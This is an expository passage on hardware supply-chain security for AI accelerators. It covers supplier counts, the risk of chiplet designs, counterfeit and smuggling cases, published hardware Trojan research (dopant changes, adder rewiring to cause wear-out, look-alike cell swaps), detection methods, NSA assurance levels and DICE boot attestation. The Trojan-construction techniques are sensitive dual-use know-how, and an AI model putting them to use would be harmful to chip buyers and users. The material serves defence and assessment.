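An accelerator may pass through several companies before it reaches the customer. AMD sells through distributors, who resell to sub-distributors and server makers, and its agreements usually give distributors limited rights to return stock. If returned stock goes back on sale, an attacker could slip in a tampered product in its original box, as in the attack Huang describes. People with access to the installed machine can also copy data passing through it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes attack, in which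 someone with physical access to a GPU extracts entire neural networks from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and its host.

### An accelerator with 24 pieces of silicon

AMD's MI455X, introduced in 2026, shows how the list changes for a chiplet design. AMD counts 12 logic dies in the package: eight for computing, two for input and output, and two "fabric and cache" dies, which link the others and store frequently used data. Twelve stacks of HBM sit beside them. The table compares the MI455X with the MI300X and the MI350 series, using AMD's published counts.

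| Part | MI300X | MI350 series | MI455X | Designer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 8 | 8 | 8 | AMD | TSMC |
| Input/output dies | 4 | 2 | 2 | AMD | TSMC |
| Fabric and cache dies | 0 | 0 | 2 | AMD | TSMC |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 8 | 12 | Outside memory firm | Outside memory firm |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 24 | | |

The HBM is the only part in this table that comes complete from an outside firm. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the world's supply. The table understates how much of the silicon is theirs, because each HBM stack contains many dies. An accelerator in the MI350 series has eight stacks of 12 memory dies each, or 96 in total, compared with ten dies designed by AMD.

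Most of the other entries are the same as for the single-die card, but several now occur more than once. The MI455X has three logic designs, so it needs three layouts and three sets of masks. TSMC makes all three designs. It uses its 2-nanometre process for the compute dies and, according to Tom's Hardware, a 3-nanometre process for the other two kinds.

The interposer is a new entry on the list. In the MI300X, a silicon interposer connects the input/output dies to the memory, according to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*. Someone who altered this layer could reroute or tap the traffic without touching the dies, and Vashistha and colleagues treat such interposer Trojans as a separate category. In the MI455X, the layer is part of TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging technology, so it may not add another company to the list.

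Packaging and testing involve more work and more handovers than before, because someone has to test the bare dies, combine them with the memory and test the finished package. AMD names the Taiwanese firms SPIL and KYEC, and two joint ventures with the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics, as its partners for this work across all its products, but does not say which partners handle which products.

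Moving memory into the package has mixed effects on security. A repair shop can unsolder the memory chips on an ordinary graphics card and fit others, but it can't easily do that with HBM. This rules out most cheap swaps after assembly. However, if a stack was bad when it went into the package, the buyer can't replace it without replacing the whole accelerator.

The list should extend beyond the package to the rest of the rack. AMD's Helios rack contains 72 of these accelerators (1,728 logic dies and memory stacks in total), 18 CPUs and 12 network switches. Each of the 18 accelerator trays has a management module with its own network connection, and each of the six switch trays has its own processor and boot drive. Supermicro's firmware flaws were in a management computer of this general kind, so a buyer who checked only the accelerators would miss some of the easier targets.

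### What the arithmetic can and can't tell a buyer

A simple formula appears to show that more suppliers mean much more risk. Suppose an attacker has compromised each supplier with probability p, and that the suppliers are independent. The chance that one supplier is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one bad supplier is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

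If p is 0.1%, this comes to about 0.3% for three suppliers and 1.2% for 12. When p is this small, the result is close to n × p, so four times as many suppliers means about four times the risk.

Any two dies could in principle attack each other, so the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of dies. With n dies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is three for three dies, 66 for the 12 logic dies of the MI455X, and 276 if its 12 memory stacks are included.

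These numbers are correct but don't describe the MI455X, because its 12 logic dies do not come from 12 suppliers. A Trojan in the design of the compute die would be in all eight copies, and a dishonest team at TSMC could alter any of the three designs. If the suppliers are AMD, TSMC and one memory firm, then n is 3 and the result is 0.3%. The result is the same for a single-die card that depends on a designer, a foundry and a memory firm. In this calculation, going from one die to 12 changes the result only if it brings in another company.

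The count of pairs is also misleading, because most pairs have no direct link. Tom's Hardware reports that each fabric die carries four compute dies and connects to six memory stacks, both input/output dies and the other fabric die. That makes 25 direct links, about 9% of the 276 possible pairs, and each link has a fabric die at one or both ends. A malicious fabric die could therefore access a large share of the data moving through the package, whereas a malicious memory stack could access only the data stored in it. Knowing what each die can reach is more useful than knowing how many dies there are.

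The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows p. With 12 independent suppliers, the formula gives 0.12% if p is 0.01% and 11% if p is 1%, and there is no good evidence for choosing between these values of p. The gap between the two results is much larger than the fourfold difference between three suppliers and 12. The value of p also depends on attackers as well as on the supplier. An attacker targeting a particular product will look for its weakest supplier, and a supplier of chips for military AI presumably attracts more effort than one that sells to game players.

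The formula can still help a company decide whether to add a supplier, because each new firm raises the total risk by roughly its own p. If the company thinks a new supplier is ten times as likely to have a problem as each existing one, it should count that supplier as ten existing ones.

### Do chiplets enlarge the attack surface?

Rambus, which sells security circuits for chips, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* that chiplets add security risks because someone could swap a die on its way to assembly, signals that used to stay inside one die now cross the package, and one poorly protected die can give an attacker a way into the whole device. Rambus would benefit if chip makers believed this, but the arguments are reasonable, and a buyer can test each of them against a real product.

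An outsider is unlikely to swap one of the MI455X's main dies, because they would have to make a working imitation of a 2-nanometre AMD die, and only a handful of factories could attempt that. Small, simple dies made on older processes are at greater risk. In *Chiplet Security Risks Underestimated*, an earlier Semiconductor Engineering article, Scott Best of Rambus contrasted a large die of 50 billion transistors with a single-purpose chiplet of perhaps a million. Best thought that state-funded groups could clone the small one, add something malicious and slip it into the supply chain.

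Small dies also tend to be cheap, which leaves little money to protect them. According to Best, most commercial vendors would reluctantly spend ten cents on security for a $5 chip, while others would bargain for less than a penny.

Mike Borza of the design-software company Synopsys said in the same article that chiplets are easier to probe than a single die but harder to probe than separate chips on a board. A single-die card with its memory on the board has exposed memory wiring, so HBM, which sits inside the package, makes memory traffic harder to probe. Traffic between compute dies has become easier to probe because it now crosses wiring between dies instead of staying inside one.

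The weak-die argument depends mostly on who supplies the dies. In an open market, a company could buy dies from several vendors and connect them through a shared standard such as UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express). Vashistha and colleagues explain that this would be harder to secure than today's arrangements because the buyer of a finished die would see neither its layout nor its test patterns. Only the die's designer could properly check it, and no independent body exists to check it for the buyer. Tashdid and colleagues add that many existing protections require changes to the circuit, which a company can't make to someone else's die.

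This market is still mostly a plan. In the earlier Semiconductor Engineering article, Borza said that no such mixed ecosystem existed then, and a colleague at Synopsys thought that a malicious die was unlikely to get into the supply chain of a company that designs its own dies. The single-designer arrangement that Williams and colleagues describe was still the norm in 2026. The large exception is HBM, which accelerator makers have bought from outside firms for years and rely on for every weight the model uses.

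Chiplets can arguably improve security too. A small die is easier for an attacker to clone, but it should also be easier for a defender to inspect. Chiplets also let a company choose a different factory for each part, so it could have the most sensitive circuits made somewhere it trusts. Williams and colleagues note that interposers with logic typically use old processes, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, which a trusted domestic factory could realistically provide. Splitting production this way would also keep the chiplet foundries from seeing how the whole system fits together.

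Someone has to pay for split production to gain these advantages. Tashdid and colleagues object that it depends on a trusted factory for the final steps, which limits its scale and lowers the yield. AMD would also still rely on TSMC for 2-nanometre compute dies.

The claim is largely right about an open chiplet market but mostly wrong, or at least premature, about current accelerators. Splitting a processor into 12 dies from one designer and one foundry adds some internal wiring and assembly steps, but buying even one of those dies from an unfamiliar vendor would probably matter more.

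### Fakes, diverted servers and a disputed spy chip

The best-documented incidents involve ordinary fraud. In June 2026, TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* reported that a Chinese hardware dealer had complained of buying a counterfeit card. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a similar case, in which someone bought a broken card to repair and found a realistic fake die and swapped memory. The RTX 4090 is a consumer card, and a fake of this type doesn't work, so it can't spy on anyone and an operator would discover it on the first day.

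A used or relabelled chip that works would be harder to detect. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, warns of counterfeit chips "slipping into global distribution channels". There is much less public evidence of fakes among current data-centre accelerators than among consumer cards. This may be partly because large cloud companies buy directly from the maker or its server partners. A small company that buys second-hand accelerators from a broker has more reason to worry.

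Whole servers can also leave their intended route. In October 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reported that US prosecutors had accused a technology executive of using false paperwork to smuggle $300 million worth of Nvidia AI servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The accusation is about export law and does not include tampering. If it is true, the servers passed through places that their official records did not show, and anyone who handled them there had the access listed in the last two rows of the first table.

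In the most famous allegation of deliberate tampering, Bloomberg reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had put spy chips the size of a grain of rice on server motherboards made by Supermicro, and that the boards had reached nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* covered the response from the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which asked anyone with credible intelligence to come forward. Supermicro quotes Kirstjen Nielsen, then head of the US department, as saying that officials "do not have any evidence that supports the article".

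Supermicro then hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co., which tested samples of boards in current production and of the versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and examined software and design files (MacRumors, 2018). Supermicro's executives said in a letter to customers, reported by CyberScoop, that the firm had found no evidence of malicious hardware. Supermicro chose and presumably paid the investigators, and tests on samples could miss an implant on a few selected boards. But sampling is a reasonable way to look for the large-scale operation that Bloomberg had described.

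Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He also thought there were easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Supermicro's later firmware flaws support that second point, since exploiting them required no extra hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a sequel in February 2021. Fortune (2021) covered the sequel and described the original as "widely disputed". No photograph or board has settled the matter since, and the story is best treated as unproven and probably wrong in its main claim. Even if it were right, it would show that a motherboard had been altered, not an accelerator.

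Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit in an AI accelerator that was in use.

This is fairly good evidence against a widespread Trojan that acts often, because thousands of companies run these chips and many would notice strange behaviour. It is weak evidence against a rare one, because few people look inside modern accelerators, inspection usually destroys the chip, and a company or government that found something might keep it secret. For most buyers, flawed firmware and dishonest resellers are more likely problems, and they should probably spend money on preventing those first.

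*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival governments would all have to trust in order to check one another's AI work. According to the paper, hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most settings, but they are in this one because the possible attackers include the most capable states. Each government would need confidence in every company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel. Processors with open designs offer a partial precedent, but they are far slower than current AI chips, and building enough confidence in those chips could take years of joint work.

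## Checking dies and designs before assembly

A company that joins dies into an accelerator can look for malicious circuits, called hardware Trojans, in the design files, in the behaviour of the finished dies and in images of their layers. Because nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan in a working AI accelerator, researchers have had to test these checks on Trojans they built or simulated, so the results depend heavily on how cleverly those Trojans were designed.

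### Trojans that researchers have built

In 2008 Samuel King and colleagues at the University of Illinois built a malicious processor by adding 1,341 logic gates to Leon3, an open design with about 1.8 million gates, an increase of less than 0.1%. When the processor received a network packet containing a particular sequence of bytes, it ran instructions that the operating system could not see, and these let the attacker log in with full control of the machine. The operating system and the login program were unmodified, so an audit of either would have found nothing wrong.

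A Trojan doesn't need extra gates. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how a factory could sabotage a circuit by changing only its dopants, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts. This can leave a transistor permanently on or off while its shape and wiring stay the same. Their main example was the published design of the random number generator in Intel processors. The change could reduce the real randomness in a 128-bit output to 32 bits, which leaves an attacker about four billion possibilities to try. This Trojan has no trigger because it is always active, yet the output would still pass statistical tests of randomness.

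The wear-out attack in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* adds no gates either. It only rewires full adders inside the accelerator's multiply-and-add circuits. Each full adder sums three bits, and their order doesn't affect the sum, so an attacker can swap two input wires without changing any answer. But the swap changes which transistors spend most of their time under electrical stress. Stressed transistors gradually need a higher voltage to switch, so they respond more slowly. The attacker picks adders on the slowest paths through the multiplier, which have the least time to spare. After some years, results on those paths arrive too late and the accelerator uses wrong values.

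In circuit simulations of four years' use, based on a standard model of ageing, the attack reduced accuracy by an average of 51% for image-recognition networks, 26% for networks that process graphs and 14% for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The largest reduction was 64%. Nobody has yet aged a real chip with this change. The smaller effect on transformers matters for a buyer who mainly wants to run language models, though a 14% loss would still ruin most uses.

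### Reviewing and verifying the design

Engineers describe a chip in a language that resembles program code. Design software converts this source into a netlist, which lists every gate and connection, and then into a layout. A reviewer who has the source can look for logic that the specification doesn't call for or that almost never becomes active in simulation. The Illinois Trojan was a change to the source, so a careful reviewer might have spotted it, but its 1,341 gates can correspond to a small amount of code in a very large design.

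Formal verification goes further by proving that a design has a stated property for every possible input. For example, an engineer might prove that the processor enters its most privileged mode only through the events listed in the manual. Attempting such a proof could have exposed the Illinois processor, but only if someone had thought of the right property to check. "Contains nothing malicious" can't be stated as a single property, and proofs about large circuits can take more computing time than a company has.

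A related method, equivalence checking, proves that the netlist computes the same function as the source. This would catch a design tool that inserted a new function, especially if the checker came from a different vendor. Wheeler's second compiler can expose a corrupted first one for the same reason. Equivalence checking would not catch the wear-out attack, because swapping two inputs of an adder doesn't change the function it computes. No check on design files can catch a change that the factory makes later.

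AI systems can now do part of this work. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tried an automated AI workflow on one module of NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to the accelerator's other units, some of which can access memory directly. The AI listed the signals an attacker might want to control and matched them to a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses. It identified a possible lack of access control, then wrote tests for it.

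In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of the 31 test requests to other units without checking whether the sender had permission. It also accepted the remaining request, but sent it to a dummy destination because the address belonged to no unit. The module doesn't check permission because each request consists of 16 bits of address, 32 bits of data and two bits describing the operation, which leaves no room to identify the sender. The signal that tells senders the module is ready is also permanently on.

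This is a missing safeguard rather than a Trojan, and it may be harmless in a product where another circuit filters requests first. Hasan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the module itself. The result also rests on simulated tests, without a formal proof. It is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for ordinary design weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it can find Trojans, because the missing check affected every request the team tried, while a well-designed Trojan might affect one in billions.

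### Detectors that learn from examples

Some researchers train a classifier on clean and infected designs instead of writing properties to prove. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model tuned on hardware code to turn each module of a design into a list of numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers. The classifier told infected modules from clean ones with an F1 score of 0.99. A second classifier identified the Trojan's lines of code with a score of up to 0.93.

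The F1 score combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of flagged modules that are really infected, and recall (R) is the share of infected modules that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The 0.99 score came from a test much easier than a real inspection. The team collected about 4,000 small designs from public code and teaching materials, each with a single top-level module, and had GPT-4.1 write four kinds of Trojan into them. The training and test modules both came from this collection. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise how GPT-4.1 writes Trojans, and a human attacker would write them differently.

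About 80% of the modules were infected, which also inflates the score. A program that labelled every module as infected would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.89.

Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker learn from the detector in *TrojanGYM*. They asked four language models to insert Trojans into a memory, an encryption circuit, a communication circuit and a small processor. Their system compiled each altered design, checked that it still worked, and passed it to a detector that analyses it as a graph of connected operations. If the detector found the Trojan, the language model received the detector's confidence scores and tried again, up to four times. GPT-5 would have refused to write Trojans, so the team used the older GPT-4 along with models from Google, Meta and Anthropic.

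Up to 68.75% of the resulting Trojans escaped detection. That equals 11 out of 16, and four designs with four kinds of Trojan would make 16 cases, so the figure may be based on a small number of attempts. The team also built a detector that raised the detection rate on the hardest Trojans from 0% to 60%.

The survey by Knechtel and colleagues reports a 99% F1 score for TrojanLoC and an 83% escape rate for TrojanGYM. The current TrojanGYM paper gives 68.75%, possibly because the survey used an earlier version. These results do not show that attackers are winning or that a detector with a 99% score would have stopped the attack, because TrojanGYM attacked graph-based detectors and did not test TrojanLoC. The measures also differ, since an escape rate counts only missed Trojans, while an F1 score also takes false alarms into account. TrojanLoC was tested on Trojans fixed in advance, whereas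 TrojanGYM rewrote its Trojans until they escaped or it ran out of attempts.

A fair comparison would run the TrojanGYM loop against TrojanLoC. TrojanLoC's score would probably fall, since the attacker could keep whichever version the classifier missed, but only the experiment would show by how much. Small differences in set-up can change the results a great deal. Sreekumar and colleagues describe two earlier papers that tested graph-based detectors on the same Trojans. The first reported detecting none of them, and the second reported a much higher detection rate without explaining what had changed.

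### Why most alarms would be false

Even if a detector really were right 99% of the time, most of its alarms would be false if Trojans are rare. Suppose a company checks 1,000,000 modules, of which 100 contain Trojans. A test that flags 99% of the bad modules and 1% of the good ones would flag 99 bad modules and 9,999 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad modules | 99 | 1 | 100 |
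| Good modules | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. If an engineer needs an hour to investigate each alarm, the company pays for roughly five years of work to find 99 bad modules.

The same test would look excellent on the TrojanLoC data, where 80% of modules are infected. A detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% give an F1 score of 0.99 on that data, but only about 0.02 if 100 modules in a million are infected. The score falls because there are far more good modules for the test to flag by mistake, even though it recognises Trojans just as well.

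For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. An easier option is to run a second test on the flagged modules. If the second test has the same accuracy and makes unrelated mistakes, about 98 bad modules and 100 good ones will remain flagged. Two classifiers trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second test should work differently, for instance by proving a property of the flagged module.

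The rate of 100 in a million is an assumption. Real Trojans may well be much rarer, and in a clean design every alarm is false. The detection rate is also uncertain, because a skilled attacker will test the design against available detectors before submitting it. A learned detector is useful for deciding which modules a reviewer should read first, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a design is clean.

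### Testing and measuring the finished die

Once the dies come back from the foundry, the company tests each one by applying inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. These tests are good at finding manufacturing defects, which tend to disturb common operations, but poor at finding a Trojan with a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values a second would need about 585 years on average to find it.

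Many chips also test themselves, using built-in circuits that feed in patterns and compress the responses into a short signature. Because the signature is short, an altered circuit can produce the correct one by chance. The probability is about one in four billion for a 32-bit signature, but an attacker who knows the test can adjust the Trojan until the signature matches. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) proposes making the test patterns depend on a key that the owner programs after manufacture, so that the factory can't predict them. It also notes that a malicious factory can alter any detection circuit added to the chip.

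Engineers can look for physical side effects instead of wrong answers. Extra gates draw some power, and a gate attached to an existing wire slightly slows the signal on it. The tester measures power or timing and compares it with that of a "golden chip", which is known to match the design. This can reveal a Trojan that has never been triggered. But two good chips of the same design also differ, because manufacturing is never uniform. That variation could easily hide an addition as small as the Illinois one if the tester measured only total power. Measuring small regions or individual signal paths gives a better chance of detecting it.

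The golden chip is also hard to obtain. A company can measure a few dies, take them apart to confirm that they match the design, and keep the measurements as its reference. This helps if someone later mixes altered dies into the supply. But if the alteration is in the factory's masks, every die contains it, so there is no unaltered die to use as a reference.

Stress tests might help detect the wear-out attack. Heat and high voltage speed up this kind of ageing, so a buyer could age a few sample dies and see whether their multipliers slow down too soon. This would use up the samples, and the buyer would need to know how quickly a normal die of that design ages.

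Designers can also make a chip harder for an attacker to modify. *T-TER* (2019) proposes putting guard wires around the most sensitive wires, so that a factory can't connect a Trojan to them without making a change that a test can detect. It was a response to A2, a Trojan that needs little more space than a single gate. A2 stores a small charge each time a chosen wire switches, and acts when enough charge has built up.

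### Comparing the silicon with its layout

The most direct check is to look at the circuits and compare them with the layout the designer sent to the factory. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They imaged each chip from the back with an electron microscope. Making altered chips would have been expensive, so they altered the layout files instead, which produced the same kind of mismatch. Each change replaced one standard cell, a small ready-made circuit from the factory's library, with another.

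The comparison found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three it missed were at 28 nanometres. Electronics For You reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one per 3,000, and notes that at 28 nanometres a small impurity could obscure a whole row of cells. The false-alarm rate is far below the 1% in the example above, yet only about 7% of the alarms were real. Unlike in that example, an analyst can check 500 pictures by eye in a reasonable time.

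The 2023 results left open whether better microscopes would solve the problem at 28 nanometres. To find out, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images. The new method focused on vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many copies of each type of cell to remove noise. It found every planted change on all four chips. It produced fewer false alarms on three of them but more on the 65-nanometre chip, where it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

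In all four libraries, the team also found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in these images. Most pairs are opposites. One cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other inverts it, or one always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1. The 28-nanometre library had markedly more of these pairs than the older ones. The changes planted in 2023 used randomly chosen cells, so finding every change did not prove that the method could find the hardest ones.

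Dorschel and colleagues used the look-alike cells to design a backdoor in Ibex, a small open processor core, that gives a program privileges it should not have. An inspector with images like those from 2023 could not see it. One person with access to the layout files could make the swap without controlling the whole factory, and the normal production process would then build the backdoor into the chips.

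A designer who knows about the problem can find the look-alike pairs by comparing the cells in a library, and can then have the design software avoid those cells, with little effect on area or speed. Imaging that shows dopants could also distinguish the cells in some of the pairs, and could in principle expose the 2013 Trojan, but it is much more expensive. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which lies just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

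These results are only a rough guide for current accelerators. The newest chip in the study used a 28-nanometre process, while AMD's MI455X uses 2- and 3-nanometre ones. Smaller features are harder to photograph, and if the trend across the four libraries continues, look-alike cells could also be more common in newer chips.

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the die, so a company can inspect only samples. One good inspection could be enough to detect a change in the masks, since every die has it, but sampling works badly when only some dies have been swapped. If a fraction f of the dies are bad, a random sample of n dies has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. With 1% bad, a company would have to destroy 299 dies for a 95% chance of including a bad one.

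### What a buyer loses with a bought-in chiplet

AMD can apply most of these checks to its own compute dies, because it has the source, the layout and the test patterns. A company that buys a finished chiplet usually receives none of those materials.

| Check | What it requires | What the buyer of a chiplet can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Design review, formal proofs, learned detectors | The design's source or netlist | Nothing directly, except ask the seller for results |
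| Functional tests | The specification, and ideally the factory's test patterns | Test the documented functions |
| Power and timing comparison | A known-good die | Compare samples with one another |
| Imaging | The layout file | Compare images of several samples, or reconstruct the circuit from them |

Comparing samples can expose a substituted die or a batch from a different factory, but not a Trojan that every sample contains, such as one the chiplet's own designer put there.

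A buyer could in principle reconstruct the circuit by opening the chip, recovering the layout and then recovering the netlist. Cyberagentur (2026), the German government's cybersecurity research agency, covers these steps in a study of supply chains. The buyer would then still have to work out what the circuit is supposed to do. The whole process might be reasonable for a small chiplet made on an old process node, but it would be an enormous job for a modern compute die.

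No universal standard for validating chiplets existed in 2022, according to Vashistha and colleagues. A large buyer could negotiate for more evidence. For example, a laboratory that both sides accept could examine the design files under a confidentiality agreement. A small buyer probably has little chance of getting this. Accelerator makers already face a version of this problem with HBM.

### Records, custody and the NSA's assurance levels

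A buyer who can't examine a circuit has to rely mostly on evidence of where the part came from. A provenance record states who designed and made a die, and when. A hardware bill of materials lists the parts inside a product, ideally with their suppliers and batch numbers. A chain-of-custody record shows who held the part at each handover and whether the seals were intact on arrival.

These records can show that a batch passed through an unknown broker or spent two unexplained weeks in a warehouse. A company can also use them to check that every die is accounted for. If a factory made 10,000 dies and the records show 9,000 delivered and 700 destroyed, the company should investigate the other 300, which could be rejects or extra copies headed for the grey market. If an inspector later finds a bad batch of memory, a detailed bill of materials shows which accelerators contain it.

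Custody records cannot show that a supplier did its work honestly. If someone inserted a Trojan at the correct factory on the correct date, the chip's records would still be correct. Records are therefore most useful against fakes and diversion, though people can also falsify them, as prosecutors allege in the Nvidia smuggling case. *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance* (Nenni, 2025) describes assurance as combining evidence from design, manufacturing and later monitoring into one explicit case. A custody record makes more sense as part of such a case than alone.

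In *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), the US National Security Agency (NSA) sets out a method for deciding how much evidence is enough. It defines hardware assurance as an "evidence-supported level of confidence" that a device contains nothing unexpected because of an adversary or a known vulnerability. It sets three levels according to what would happen if the system failed or an enemy subverted it. At level 1, the US government would lose some capability but its essential military operations would continue. At level 2, the consequences would be grave, but backup systems could take over. Level 3 covers failures that could threaten the government's existence or spread across many military systems.

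The NSA then ranks possible attacks by the access, technology and investment they require, and by their usefulness to the attacker. Usefulness depends on how much damage an attack does and how precisely the attacker can aim it. The Illinois backdoor is very useful by these criteria, because the attacker chooses the machine and the moment. The wear-out attack is harder to aim, because it affects every chip with the change and takes years to work. The NSA still asks level 3 programmes to analyse which attacks that cannot be aimed precisely matter to their own system.

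NSA guidance allows a programme to give a less important component a lower assurance level than the system as a whole, but not lower than that of any component that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it. The NSA's example is a simple power-management part, whose subversion could still be catastrophic. By the same reasoning, a cheap input/output die with unrestricted access to a compute die's memory needs as much checking as the compute die. The integrator can avoid some of that checking by placing a filter between the two dies.

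In August 2026 the NSA published more detailed guidance, with a catalogue of threats to custom chips and recommended practices for level 1. Reports for the other two levels are to follow. The catalogue sorts threats into 18 categories, including design software and licensed circuit blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus explains that US military programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they obtain a waiver, and that the NSA recommends extra validation for work done elsewhere.

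Rambus also reports that the level 1 guidance mainly covers packages with a single die. Packages with several chips and the firmware that runs on the chip are outside its primary scope, although parts of the advice may still apply to packages with several chips. In 2022 the NSA planned guides at all three levels for off-the-shelf parts, which include ordinary commercial accelerators, but the list in the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, which includes the August 2026 reports, contains none of them.

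## Giving each die an identity and checking what it boots

Someone can still swap a die or alter its firmware after inspection, so a package needs to check itself each time it powers on. In the usual design, each die derives its cryptographic keys from a secret number it holds. The die checks the signature on its firmware and records a measurement of the code it starts. It then proves its identity to the neighbouring dies and agrees on a key with them to protect the data on the wires between the dies.

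### A secret from the factory or from the silicon

The simplest secret is a random number that the factory writes into fuses, which are one-time switches inside the die. It costs very little and reads the same every time, but the factory's equipment could keep a copy. The Trusted Computing Group's industry standard *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) accepts that the manufacturer may know the secret.

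Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their dies, reduces this risk in two ways. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, a die can produce the number with its own random number generator, so no outside machine has to supply it. The fuses hold the number in scrambled form, and the hardware unscrambles it at start-up with a key built into the circuit. But a whole class of devices shares that key, so someone who extracted it from one die would be closer to reading the fuses of the others.

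Some attacks on the production line don't require a copy of the secret. A compromised machine could write the same secret into several dies. It could also intercept a die's certificate request and substitute its own, so that the maker certifies an impostor. Caliptra 2.0 added an integrity check for these requests.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret from tiny random differences between dies, so no secret has to be written into the die. In an arbiter PUF, a signal travels along two paths designed to be equally fast, and a small circuit outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which path is faster. An input called the challenge sets the route, so one PUF can compare many different pairs of paths. The factory can't choose the results, and the die holds no stored copy of the secret while the power is off.

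The races are noisy because temperature, voltage and age all affect delays. If each bit comes out wrong 2% of the time, the chance of reading a 256-bit key correctly is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, and a key with even one wrong bit is useless. Taking the majority of five readings of each bit raises the chance to about 98% if the errors are independent. In practice some races are always nearly tied, so designers also discard the unstable bits and apply error correction.

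PUFs that reveal their answers are also vulnerable to modeling. In a plain arbiter PUF, a path's delay is roughly the sum of its stages' delays, so an attacker who collects enough challenges and answers can train a model to predict the rest. Using the PUF only to make an internal key mostly prevents this, since outsiders never see the answers.

The factory stays in the trusted computing base even with a PUF, because someone has to read the PUF once, or certify the public key derived from it, and a dishonest factory could enrol the wrong die. For most accelerators, a number generated inside the die and stored in fuses is probably good enough, and it is easier to make reliable than a PUF.

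A buyer can also add a secret that the factory never saw. Caliptra reserves 32 bytes of fuses for this secret, and the die mixes it into a new identity that an attacker with a stolen factory secret can't compute. The buyer has to register the new identity carefully, because the same attacker could try to register a forged one during installation. On a second-hand chip, the earlier owner may have already used up the fuses.

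### How DICE ties keys to firmware

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is the Trusted Computing Group's scheme for deriving keys that depend on both the die and its firmware. At start-up, the hardware measures the first layer of code and combines the measurement with the die's secret. It then blocks access to the secret until the next reset, erases any traces of it from memory, and passes only the combined value to the first layer.

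Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats the calculation for each later layer, with the current layer's secret in place of the die's. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference gave the general step as code that amounts to this:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(next layer's code and configuration)).

H is an ordinary hash. HMAC is a keyed hash, which mixes a message with a secret key so that nobody can compute the result without the key or recover the key from the result.

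Suppose a die with secret S₀ starts a boot loader, then its main firmware, then a management program, and someone has changed one byte of the main firmware.

| Layer | Its secret | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(boot loader)) | Same, because both inputs are the same |
| Main firmware | S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(main firmware)) | Different, because the hash of the firmware is different |
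| Management program | S₃ = HMAC(S₂, H(management program)) | Different, because S₂ is different, although the program itself is intact |

The altered firmware can't calculate the old S₂, because that requires S₁, which the boot loader erased before handing over control. If the changed byte were in the boot loader, all three secrets would be different.

Each layer uses its secret to generate a key pair and signs a certificate for the next layer's public key and measurement. These certificates form a chain from the maker to the running firmware. If a bug leaks S₂, the patched firmware automatically gets a new S₂ (Trusted Computing Group, 2023).

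Nothing in the scheme measures the code that performs the first calculation. Some manufacturers can update that code after sale, and an update normally leaves the keys unchanged, so the die's owner has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

### Refusing bad firmware as well as recording it

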